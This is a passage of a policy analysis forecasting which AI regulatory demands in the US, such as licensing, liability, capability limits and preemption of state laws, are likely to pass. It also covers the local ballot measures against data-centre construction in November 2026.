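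A licence for every advanced model is less likely. Licensing would resemble current practice, and OpenAI advocated it in 2023, but it would make an occasional obstacle permanent. The administration might also not want to be bound by fixed procedures.

Demands for liability and for limits on the growth of capabilities are the least likely to succeed. Wiener removed similar liability from his second California bill, and its cost to a company has no obvious ceiling. There is no agreed way to measure how fast capabilities grow, so it would be unclear when a company had exceeded a limit. A limit would also affect the military and commercial advantage over China that Trump has cited in opposing a slowdown. The forecast for liability is less certain, because the Senate's September draft would have imposed a duty of care on companies. Another serious incident with identifiable victims could quickly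 make that duty popular.

The protection of state laws is the hardest provision to predict. Companies want a single national rule more than almost anything else in these bills, so supporters may give up that protection in exchange for testing or blocking powers. If Congress passes liability or growth limits but rejects compulsory incident reports, the features will have been poor predictors of which demands succeed.

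### The November votes on data centres

The AI industry's clearest defeats in 2026 came in local elections. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states that would restrict construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These campaigns had advantages that national ones lack. A town can refuse a building without anyone else's consent, residents can see whether construction has begun, and a company from elsewhere bears most of the cost of refusal. Capital B reported that opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so they did not have to convince anyone about superintelligence.

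A company turned away by one town can look for another, as with Europe's refusal of modified crops. Enough refusals could slow construction, especially where sites with a good power supply are scarce, but nobody has shown that the November votes delayed the training of any model. The voters' reasons also limit how far safety campaigners can rely on these voters as allies. A developer that pays for its own power plant, recycles its water and cuts its emissions would answer most of the complaints, and could then build a larger data centre.
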